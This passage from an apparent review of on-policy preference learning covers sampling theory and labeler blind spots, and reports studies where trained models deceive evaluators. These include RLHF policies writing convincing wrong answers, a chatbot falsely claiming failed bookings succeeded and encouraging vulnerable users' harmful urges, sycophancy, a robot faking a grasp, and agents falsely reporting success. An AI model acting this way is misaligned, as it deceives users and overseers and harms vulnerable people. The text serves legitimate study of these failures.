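Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why fresh labels can speed up learning from one round to the next. A sufficiently large first batch moves the policy closer to the target policy, which would be ideal if developers knew the true preferences. The improved policy more often produces the responses that distinguish good policies near the target, so its samples cover the target better. This makes the next batch more informative than the first, and it moves the policy closer still. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

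In their model, a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, and learning means estimating the weights. Let C be the coverage coefficient at the start (defined here through the features), R the largest possible distance between the initial and target weights, and ε the error that developers will accept. Leaving out constants and minor terms, the number of comparisons required is

- C / ε² in the worst case, if all responses come from the initial policy
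- the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R/ε), if each round samples from the current policy.

With C at 10,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, the first formula gives 1,000,000 comparisons and the second about 39,000, spread over roughly four rounds of 10,000. Increasing the precision tenfold would raise the first number to 100,000,000 but the second only to about 250,000.

Even with fresh sampling, every batch in this calculation needs about C comparisons, including the first, and the theorem gives no guarantee for smaller batches. A project with poor initial coverage and small weekly batches might never begin the sequence of improvements. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the best schedule has a large first batch, then shrinking batches, then a large final one. The 2019 language model project also collected most of its labels early, but without a final increase.

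Experiments on chat data fit the predicted pattern. Kim, Yun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, using a reward model for all the training labels. They compared its answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge and adjusts for length. The model's win rate was 32.0% before DPO and 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. With fresh data, it was 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so fresh data did better only from the second round on.

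According to the paper, these gains can be lost if each round applies the KL penalty against the previous round's policy. The effects of the reward then multiply, and K rounds amount to one round with β divided by K. As K grows, the policy collapses onto the single response with the highest reward. A method that updates this way peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. In the worked example, updating the reference policy each round raised the share of responses with the hidden flaw to about 95%.

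### A sampler designed before training

Kim, Yun and colleagues also show that developers do not need to take every sample from the current policy. Their hybrid sampler draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that developers compute before training.

The fixed half adapts *G-optimal design*, a method from experimental statistics for choosing a limited number of measurements so that the largest uncertainty in any prediction is as small as possible. Here the measurements are comparisons and the predictions are differences between scores. For each prompt, the design picks responses whose features vary enough to estimate all the weights. It then picks the prompts that provide the most information across the whole set.

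Two rounds are enough with this sampler. In the first round, the fixed half ensures that the updated policy covers the target, however poor the starting policy's coverage was. Samples from the updated policy then refine the estimate in the second round. The number of comparisons per round is proportional to d × R² / ε², where d is the number of features, and no longer depends on the coverage coefficient.

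This result matters to the dispute because reward-model scores play no part in choosing the fixed half of the data, so adversarial selection can't fill that half with overrated responses. But the design depends on knowing the features. If no feature describes a flaw, the design does not select for responses that differ in it. It also requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, and the paper's experiments test ordinary on-policy training instead of this sampler.

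### Early evidence from robots and chatbots

The first experimental support came before the theory. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout, performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had learned only part of what the game rewards, and the agent maximized that part.

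In these tests, a program gave the feedback instead of a human. It answered each query by picking the clip with the higher true reward, and it supplied 5,500 labels per run for Atari games and 700 for simulated robots. The program had no blind spots, so it could detect every flaw the agent discovered. The experiment shows that fresh comparisons correct a reward model when the labels are right, but it could not show what happens when they are systematically wrong.

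Bai and colleagues had people compare responses for helpfulness. They collected about 44,000 comparisons from early models, 52,000 from rejection sampling and, over roughly five weeks, another 22,000 from refreshed policies. The average reward-model score of the responses rose with each set, so the later data reached the high-scoring region where the reward model had been unreliable.

Crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the verdict that refreshing helped, so a blind spot they share could make the improvement look larger than it is. In the worked example, refreshing does help, raising the share of sound responses from 31% to 47%. Judges who share the labelers' preferences would choose the refreshed policy over the first optimized policy 59% of the time. Judges who notice both flaws, and prefer a sound response to a response with either flaw 70% of the time, would choose it 53%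 of the time.

The two groups disagree more sharply about whether the whole procedure helped. Judges with the blind spot prefer the refreshed policy to the original reference policy 60% of the time. Judges who notice both flaws prefer it only 41% of the time, because 90% of the reference policy's responses were sound. A preference among crowdworkers is therefore good evidence that refreshing corrected flaws they can see, but it can't rule out a net loss in quality. Nothing in the published comparison suggests that Anthropic's policies got worse in this way, but the test could not have detected it if they had.

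### When fresh samples help most

Fresh samples are of little use if the policy rarely writes good responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that the value of fresh samples depends on how far training has progressed. They ran two rounds of DPO on several language models, using either a fixed public dataset or fresh samples in each round. They labeled all the data with the same preference model, PairRM. The table shows how many points each kind of data added to the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

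| Model at the start of the round | Win rate before | Gain from off-policy data | Gain from on-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B after one off-policy round | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr 7B after one on-policy round | 13.7% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Zephyr is the most informative case because the better data source changed during training. At first, the public dataset helped it more than twice as much as its own responses did. After one round on that dataset, its own responses helped four times as much as the dataset. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages, with diverse responses needed until the model has learned which kinds of responses are preferred, and good responses needed after that.

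To test the explanation, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than those in the public dataset but less diverse. Zephyr gained 5.4 points when this was the first round of training, and 8.6 points when it was the second round, after training on the public dataset. Since the Llama responses were off-policy for Zephyr in both rounds, quality accounts for part of the later benefit. But in the second round, training on Zephyr's own responses gained 4 points more than training on Llama's.

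Pan and colleagues found a similar dependence when they used fresh samples only as rejected responses. When the chosen responses were good, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When they were weak, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. A fresh sample that shows the model's mistakes is more useful when the other response shows how to avoid them.

Sun and colleagues propose a test for when to switch to on-policy data. The preference model compares the current policy's responses with off-policy responses to the same prompts, and if the policy's responses win more than half the time, developers should train on them. For Zephyr, the policy's win rate rose from 40% to 66% after the off-policy round, in line with the table. The test was wrong for the Zephyr model that started with an on-policy round. Its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but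 off-policy data still helped it more.

The test also has the same blind spots as its judge. In the worked example, judges who like the hidden flaw prefer the refreshed policy's responses to the reference policy's 60% of the time. Anyone following the test would therefore sample from the refreshed policy, even though its responses are sound about half as often as the reference policy's.

### What the labels are assumed to mean

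All these results assume that labels, apart from random noise, express what developers want. Song and colleagues measure success by the same reward function that generates the labels. Wu and colleagues assume that the true preference model both produces the labels and defines the best policy. The DPO experiments treat a reward model's choices as correct, as does a four-round simulation in which Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization declined from one round to the next. Kim, Yun and colleagues explicitly assume that the source of the labels is exact, since otherwise the learned preferences "will end up converging to that of the oracle."

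Every theorem still holds if R^human replaces R*. Fresh sampling then leads quickly to the policy that is ideal by the labelers' standards.

In the worked example, the refresh round produces the labelers' ideal policy, in which 47% of responses are sound and 53% have the hidden flaw. Suppose a response with either flaw is really 0.847 points worse than a sound one. This policy then scores 0.68 points below the best achievable on true quality minus the KL penalty. More comparisons, better coverage and further rounds don't change that shortfall, because they only bring the policy closer to the wrong target. The faster convergence that Kim, Yun and colleagues proved would bring it to that target sooner.

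Without the assumption, the case for fresh samples applies only to flaws that labelers can see. Random labeling mistakes still average out, and the formula for score corrections still holds because it compares the reward model only with the labels.

Correcting the labelers' errors also requires coverage. In the worked example, a better labeler could mark down the hidden flaw in more than twice as many pairs from the first optimized policy as from the reference policy. Whether those pairs help or harm depends on who labels them. Developers who don't trust their labelers with the new responses can still use unlabeled samples to limit the policy's drift, as Song and colleagues did.

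## Whether labelers miss the flaws that optimization produces

How much a refresh round helps depends on what share of the optimized policy's flaws labelers can see. In the worked example, the visible and hidden flaws were equally common at the start, and refreshing raised the share of sound responses from 31% to 47%. If 9% of the reference policy's responses had the visible flaw and 1% had the hidden one, refreshing would raise the share from 31% to 81%. If 1% had the visible flaw and 9% had the hidden one, the share would rise to 33%.

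Researchers can't easily measure this share in ordinary chatbot training, because they would need a judge who sees what labelers miss. They come closest with tasks that have known answers.

### People judging a policy before and after training

In 2024, Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained policies on a reading task and a programming task, then asked people to judge responses from before and after training.

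In the reading task, the policy answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset, which average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). For each question, it chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. In the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and APPS has 34 tests per problem on average.

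Wen and colleagues trained policies against three different rewards:

- For reading, they used a task-specific reward model that had learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments.
- In a separate reading experiment, they used a general reward model that had learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers.
- For programming, they used a fixed rule that gave a reward when a program passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem.

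They chose the programming rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with their own simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

For the main study, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 readers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and 10 programmers, who were university students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes per answer. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from before or after training. The researchers had already dropped 10 readers and 10 programmers at the practice stage, some for agreeing blindly with the arguments and others for cheating or careless testing, so the remaining evaluators were probably better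 than average.

| Task and reward | Wrong responses approved before training | Wrong responses approved after training | Change in approval of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The approval rates for wrong responses cover only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the policy failed.

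Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either. Readers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after the model's training. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests. Individual error rates also rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming.

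The evaluators' comments suggest that the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training, but were consistent afterward, with invented evidence that appeared to support them. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied less on reading the code and more on testing it. One of these programs passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

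As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the gold labels. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong responses increased far less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong responses more convincing.

The study covered one round of optimization, and Wen and colleagues never retrained a reward model on the evaluators' labels.

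Evaluators also judged one response at a time, whereas labelers in RLHF usually compare two. People who approve most wrong answers may still prefer right ones. Suppose evaluators approve 65% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. Shown one of each, they would pick the right answer 58% of the time if they chose the one they approved of and flipped a coin when they approved of both or neither. These labels would be very noisy, but a reward model that fits them would still score the right answer about 0.3 points higher, so the wrong answers would count as a visible flaw, though only barely.

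### The dispute over the training setup

In the later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether ordinary training would produce these results. They examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy was given only the beginning of each passage, and in about 88% of cases this excerpt lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can do little to raise its reward except sound more convincing.

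Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, compared with about 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two experiments, but the choice of model or prompt matters too.

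Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The original code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be surprised if that explained most of the effect in the programming experiment. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

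Wen's group replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. The evaluators' three-minute limit supports this, since they would have had to read almost 1,300 words a minute, several times the normal speed, to finish an average passage. The reading experiments therefore show what can happen when neither the reward model nor the labeler can check an answer, but not how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation.

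The programming experiment is better evidence because the critique affects it less. Optimization made the wrong programs harder to catch, but evaluators still declined to approve just over half of them after training.

### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Labelers may also miss a flaw because of what they are shown. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case from Christiano and colleagues' work on simulated robots. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that on video the hand appeared to be holding it.

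Evaluators making new comparisons from the same camera view would have rewarded the trick again. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth and see that the hand was not touching the object.

In another task from the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took an evaluator less than an hour. Fresh comparisons are well suited to tasks like this, because a backflip is hard to define in code but an untrained person watching a video can tell at a glance whether the robot succeeded.

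### Learning from users who are easy to mislead

Some developers also train on ratings from users, who judge responses to their own prompts and often see only part of what the model did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest policy, had another language model rate them as a user might, and trained the policy directly on the ratings. The procedure resembles repeated refresh rounds, but without a separate reward model or human raters.

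In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating when the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if it had never attempted the booking.

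In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a wish to use drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a small group gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The formula for the ideal policy suggests why such a small group is enough. It compares the possible responses to each prompt separately, so if the prompt shows that a user is vulnerable, encouraging that user has the same advantage whether such users are 2% of the population or all of it. In these experiments, the prompts described the user's character. Having few vulnerable users may slow learning, but it doesn't change the result the formula predicts.

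The flaw is harder to find when only 2% of users are vulnerable, because a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would see about two with such users. The chatbot trained with this share of vulnerable users also scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried mixing public safety data into each round of training, including comparisons that Anthropic had published in 2022. Even when this off-policy data made up three quarters of the training set, it did little to stop the behavior, which is consistent with the case for fresh sampling.

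Paid labelers are harder to exploit than users because the policy usually has no information about the labeler who will judge its response, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many labelers share. Williams and colleagues note an exception for labelers who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. These labelers' messages may reveal what they believe or want to hear. A refresh round might therefore create more opportunities for hidden flaws if it collects comparisons from live conversations than if it gives labelers other people's prompts.

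### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, although users had liked it in tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

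Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy specifically. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some of the experienced staff who spend time talking with each new model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

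The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, which said the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

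This is good evidence that the people whose ratings help train a model can approve of a flaw that experienced reviewers partly notice. It also shows that more time and wider use can expose such a flaw quickly. OpenAI gave no figures for how often users approved sycophantic responses, so we can't tell from this case how large their blind spot was. The older reward signal had restrained the behavior, so not every source of feedback rewarded it.

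### Flaws that people catch

Any attentive reader would notice many of the flaws that optimization produces. Wen and colleagues list several from earlier research. A summarizer rewarded for sharing words with a reference summary wrote barely readable text. An agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly to collect points. They say that in most cases developers can recognize a failing model by checking a few examples. Labelers should have no trouble choosing a normal response over gibberish or repetition, so a refresh round can correct these flaws.

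These examples are weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem, because both rewards were fixed formulas. A reward model trained on human choices has learned some of what people like, so the responses it overrates should look more acceptable to people than the ones a fixed formula overrates.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

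The four reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. The models chose vague and jargon-heavy responses much more often than people did, so labelers can mostly see these flaws. For list formatting, the choices differed on only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too. If developers consider a list unsuitable for an answer, labelers may not help them remove it. People chose the flattering response about half the time, so their labels would neither encourage nor discourage flattery.

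Jargon also shows how optimization might expose a flaw. In the human comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one response had jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. But people liked the exaggerated jargon in the rewritten responses much less than the reward models did. Perhaps a few technical terms suggest expertise, but many make an answer hard to read. If so, labelers will notice the flaw once a policy overuses jargon. However, jargon in ordinary responses may also accompany real expertise, which the rewriting would not have added.

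Bharadwaj and colleagues' results probably overstate how many flaws people catch. They deliberately exaggerated each feature, whereas an optimized policy may produce a subtler version. They could also test only flaws that researchers already knew about, which excludes any that everyone has missed.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a less reassuring pattern in a shopping task, where the flaws arose from training itself. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. Vagueness that people reject in a side-by-side comparison may therefore survive when evaluators rate their satisfaction with a single answer.

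### What turns a hidden flaw into a visible one

Time is one factor. People without a time limit produced the correct answers in QuALITY, so careful readers could have identified the errors that evaluators missed in three minutes. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so they can't say how many more errors evaluators would have caught with an extra ten minutes.

Sometimes the missing information only becomes available later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that played the customer. A suitable purchase scored up to 1 point depending on its price, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. When the simulated customer gave ratings at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the average purchase score fell below zero. In one conversation,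 the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did.

When the simulated customer saw how the purchase had turned out before rating the advice, satisfaction and true value rose together. Liang and colleagues also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human users. In both cases, the evaluator no longer had to predict whether the advice was good. A labeler who reads only the conversation may therefore miss a flaw that becomes obvious to the customer a week later.

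Expertise also matters, though there is less evidence on how much. OpenAI's experienced testers noticed something that users had missed, but they couldn't say exactly what it was. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had relevant training and still approved almost half of the wrong ones. Expertise may not be enough on questions of value, because people don't always have a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the ratings of highly inconsistent labelers from two RLHF datasets. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These labelers' errors leaned in particular directions, more like a blind spot, since removing purely random errors should have had less effect on the averages.

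Tools help if they cover the errors that the policy makes. The white lines in the robot video helped because they revealed depth, which the trick depended on hiding. The programmers' testing tool worked less well because the evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, which the policy had learned to pass. If the four tests for the program described earlier had been drawn at random from the official set, the program would have passed all of them only about once in 200 tries. Better test cases would have exposed the program's errors without any extra time.

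Automated detectors can have similar gaps. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the policy from Wen and colleagues' own study.

An answer that someone can check independently leaves less room for persuasion. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that claim to have finished a task when they have failed. In a simulated telecom setting where the user could check the result, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, the figure was 75.8% among failures where the agent explicitly claimed to be done. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so the gap between them doesn't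 measure the effect of checking, which the paper treats as a hypothesis for further study.

Catching one flaw can also lead the policy to learn another. Williams and colleagues added a second language model that removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter caught this behavior less often, and a labeler who couldn't see the booking error might well mistake it for helpful advice.

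## What a surplus of flawed responses does to the refitted reward model

A batch sampled from an optimized policy contains more of the flaws that labelers miss than a batch from the reference policy. This surplus can change the reward model's scores when the model is too simple to represent the labelers' preferences, when comparisons are scarce, or when those preferences don't fit the formula that turns choices into scores. Otherwise, the scores stay the same.

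### The fitted bonus

In the worked example, labelers prefer a response with the hidden flaw to a sound one 70% of the time, so its fitted bonus is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, under any sampling. The number of these comparisons, n, affects only the precision of the estimate. If q is the share that the flawed response wins, then roughly

standard error = 1 / √(n × q × (1 − q))

The table applies this to 1,000 pairs from each policy in the example. The last column shows the factor by which the next policy (at a β of 0.282) would multiply the flaw's relative weight if the estimate were one standard error too low or too high. With the exact bonus, the factor is 20.

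| Source of the pairs | Hidden flaw against sound | Standard error of the bonus | Factor for the flaw's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90 | 0.23 | 9 to 46 |
| First optimized policy | 214 | 0.15 | 12 to 34 |
| Second optimized policy | 497 | 0.10 | 14 to 29 |

Sampling from the reference policy again would not avoid the error. Even with 90 comparisons, labelers would favor the sound response overall in fewer than one batch in 10,000. The estimate would be less precise, but equally likely to be too high or too low.

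*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons, the fitted reward approaches the reward that generated the labels, apart from a constant added to every score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the labelers use to judge it. If they treat confidence as a sign of correctness, the reward model learns to give confident responses higher scores.

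### Which pairs carry evidence about a flaw

Only mixed pairs, in which exactly one response has the flaw, reveal how labelers weigh it. When both responses have it, its bonus cancels in the score difference. If a share p of the policy's responses have the flaw and developers draw the two responses independently, the share of mixed pairs is

2p(1 − p)

| Share of responses with the flaw | Mixed pairs | Both flawed | Neither flawed | Standard error of the bonus per 1,000 pairs |
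|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 0.22 |
| 99% | 2% | 98% | 0.01% | 0.49 |

As a hidden flaw spreads from 5% to half of all responses, each batch reinforces the labelers' error more strongly. Beyond half, each batch provides less evidence because fewer pairs have the flaw in only one response. At 95%, a batch contains as few of these pairs as it did at 5%, and in most of the others, both responses have the flaw. At 99%, only about 20 pairs in a batch of 1,000 provide any evidence about the flaw.

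An optimized policy's responses may resemble each other in other ways, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels for overly similar pairs may become noisy and expensive.

The added certainty makes the reward model harder to correct if developers later discover the flaw. Suppose they have pooled the labels from the three batches in the first table, which contain 801 comparisons between a response with the hidden flaw and a sound one. They then hire better labelers, who choose the flawed response only 30% of the time. The new labelers must judge another 801 of these comparisons before the two groups' choices cancel out and the bonus falls to zero. If all three batches had come from the reference policy, 270 new comparisons would have been enough.

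Sampling from the optimized policies has therefore tripled the number of corrections required, but it can also supply them from fewer pairs. The second optimized policy yields 497 suitable comparisons per 1,000 pairs, so the 801 corrections take about 1,600 pairs. The reference policy yields only 90 per 1,000, so the 270 corrections it requires would take 3,000 pairs. This advantage disappears once nearly every response has the flaw. If 95% of responses had it, the 801 corrections would take about 8,400 pairs.

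Developers who discard the old labels avoid the backlog, but they need to know that the labels are wrong, and they lose whatever else the reward model learned from them.

### When preferences do not fit the formula

So far, the reward model could reproduce every preference in the example, which is possible only if the labelers' odds multiply. If they prefer a response with a hidden flaw to a sound one at odds of 7 to 3, and a sound response to one with a visible flaw at the same odds, then they must prefer the response with the hidden flaw to the one with the visible flaw at odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. At any other rate, the reward model can't fit all three preferences exactly, however many labels it is trained on.

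In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved that the mix of sampled responses can affect the scores. Their argument starts from the fact that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against responses drawn from the sampled policy, even if it mispredicts individual pairs.

If the fit mispredicts how often response A beats response B, and developers sample B more often, A's true average win rate shifts by a different amount than the win rate the old scores predict. The old scores no longer match the true average, so the best fit must change. Munos and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that whenever Bradley-Terry scores can't capture the preferences exactly, the best reward model depends on the policy that supplied the responses.

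Such preferences arise easily when labelers differ. Suppose three quarters of the labelers miss the hidden flaw and choose the flawed response over a sound one 90% of the time, while the remaining quarter notice the flaw and choose the flawed response 10% of the time. On average, the labelers still choose the flawed response 70% of the time. All labelers choose a response with the visible flaw over a sound one 30% of the time, as before.

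Each labeler's own choices fit the formula exactly. But the first group prefers the hidden flaw to the visible one 95% of the time, and the second does so 21% of the time. Together they choose it 77% of the time instead of the required 84%. With unlimited labels, the best fit gives these scores, relative to a sound response:

| Source of the pairs | Hidden flaw | Visible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | +0.83 | −0.83 |
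| First optimized policy | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Second optimized policy | +0.85 | −0.62 |

Sampling from the first optimized policy makes the hidden flaw's bonus smaller here. That policy produces many pairs in which one response has a hidden flaw and the other a visible one, and labelers choose the hidden flaw less often than the formula would require. If they instead chose it 95% of the time, its bonus would rise from 0.87 with the reference policy to 1.11 with the first optimized policy.

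If the flawed responses were split evenly between the two flaws, the bonus for the hidden flaw would drop from 0.76 to 0.25. If more than half of the responses in a batch had the visible flaw, the reward model would score a response with the hidden flaw below a sound one, though labelers would still prefer the flawed response 70% of the time. This correction would depend on the mix of responses, so the bonus would return once the visible flaw became rare.

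Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when sampling can change a ranking in this way. They studied Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that favors responses with higher average win rates against the sampled responses. The best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by the same average, so the ranking results apply to it too.

Chen and colleagues found sets of preferences with a clear order from best to worst where the choice of samples can push the best response down to any place but last. They also proved that this can't happen if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when A ranks above B and B above C, labelers choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. The labelers in the table satisfy this condition because 77% is more than 70%, so no mix of responses would make their reward model rank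 the hidden flaw below a sound response. The labelers who split evenly don't satisfy the condition.

For IPO, sampling matters even when labelers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Chen and colleagues proved that sampling more of the responses that labelers rank highly can widen the gaps between scores, which concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses. This happens, for example, when a few strong, clearly separated responses compete with each other and a long tail loses to all of them. In that case, if labelers rank responses with a hidden flaw near the top, on-policy sampling would increase their lead. This is a stronger argument against on-policy sampling than any from the theory of separately fitted reward models.

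Optimization also tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, and the resulting near-duplicates cause a related problem. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding near-copies of a response can significantly change the standard fit when labelers' preferences vary. They propose giving less weight in the fit to responses that resemble many others. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the labelers, duplicates changed the weighted scores much less than the standard ones. Such weights would offset the surplus, but labelers would still prefer the flaw 70% of the time.

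Munos and colleagues instead recommend a *preference model*, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins, without giving either its own score. With perfect fitting and unlimited data, it learns the labelers' preference for every pair separately, so the mix of samples no longer matters. They acknowledge that the mix can still matter somewhat if the model is approximate or the dataset is finite. Even a perfect preference model would predict that a response with the hidden flaw beats a sound one 70% of the time.

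### Random errors and shared errors

Whether an error survives refitting depends less on how often labelers make it than on whether they lean the same way. Suppose labelers correctly choose a flawed response over a sound one only 30% of the time, but a recording fault reverses a random quarter of the labels. The flawed response then wins

0.25 + (1 − 2 × 0.25) × 0.3 = 0.4

or 40% of the recorded comparisons. Its score relative to a sound response moves from −0.85 to −0.41. The gap shrinks by about half, but the reward model still ranks the two correctly. Random reversals can change the order only if they affect more than half of the labels.

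A shared error has no such limit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labelers under sustained strain may come to favor certain responses, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, with no new data, but its arithmetic applies to any error that labelers share. If a fraction f of labels come from people whose chance of choosing a response is higher by δ, the overall chance rises from p₀ to

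p₀ + f × δ

In the group of labelers described above, the quarter who notice the hidden flaw choose the flawed response 10% of the time, and the three quarters who miss it choose that response 90% of the time. Overall, the group chooses the flawed response 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 70% of the time. The flaw's score, which is the log-odds of that choice, is therefore +0.85, whereas it would be −2.20 if every labeler noticed the flaw.

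Small shared errors also matter once a policy optimizes against them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a preference from 50% to 53% changes the score difference between two responses by about 0.12. At a β of 0.1, this would more than triple how often the policy produces the favored response relative to the other.

They also distinguish an error's size from how precisely it can be measured. Suppose 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200 under the same conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between labelers in the same group. Together, these labelers provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average error, but it makes standard errors like those in the tables too small. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF labelers.

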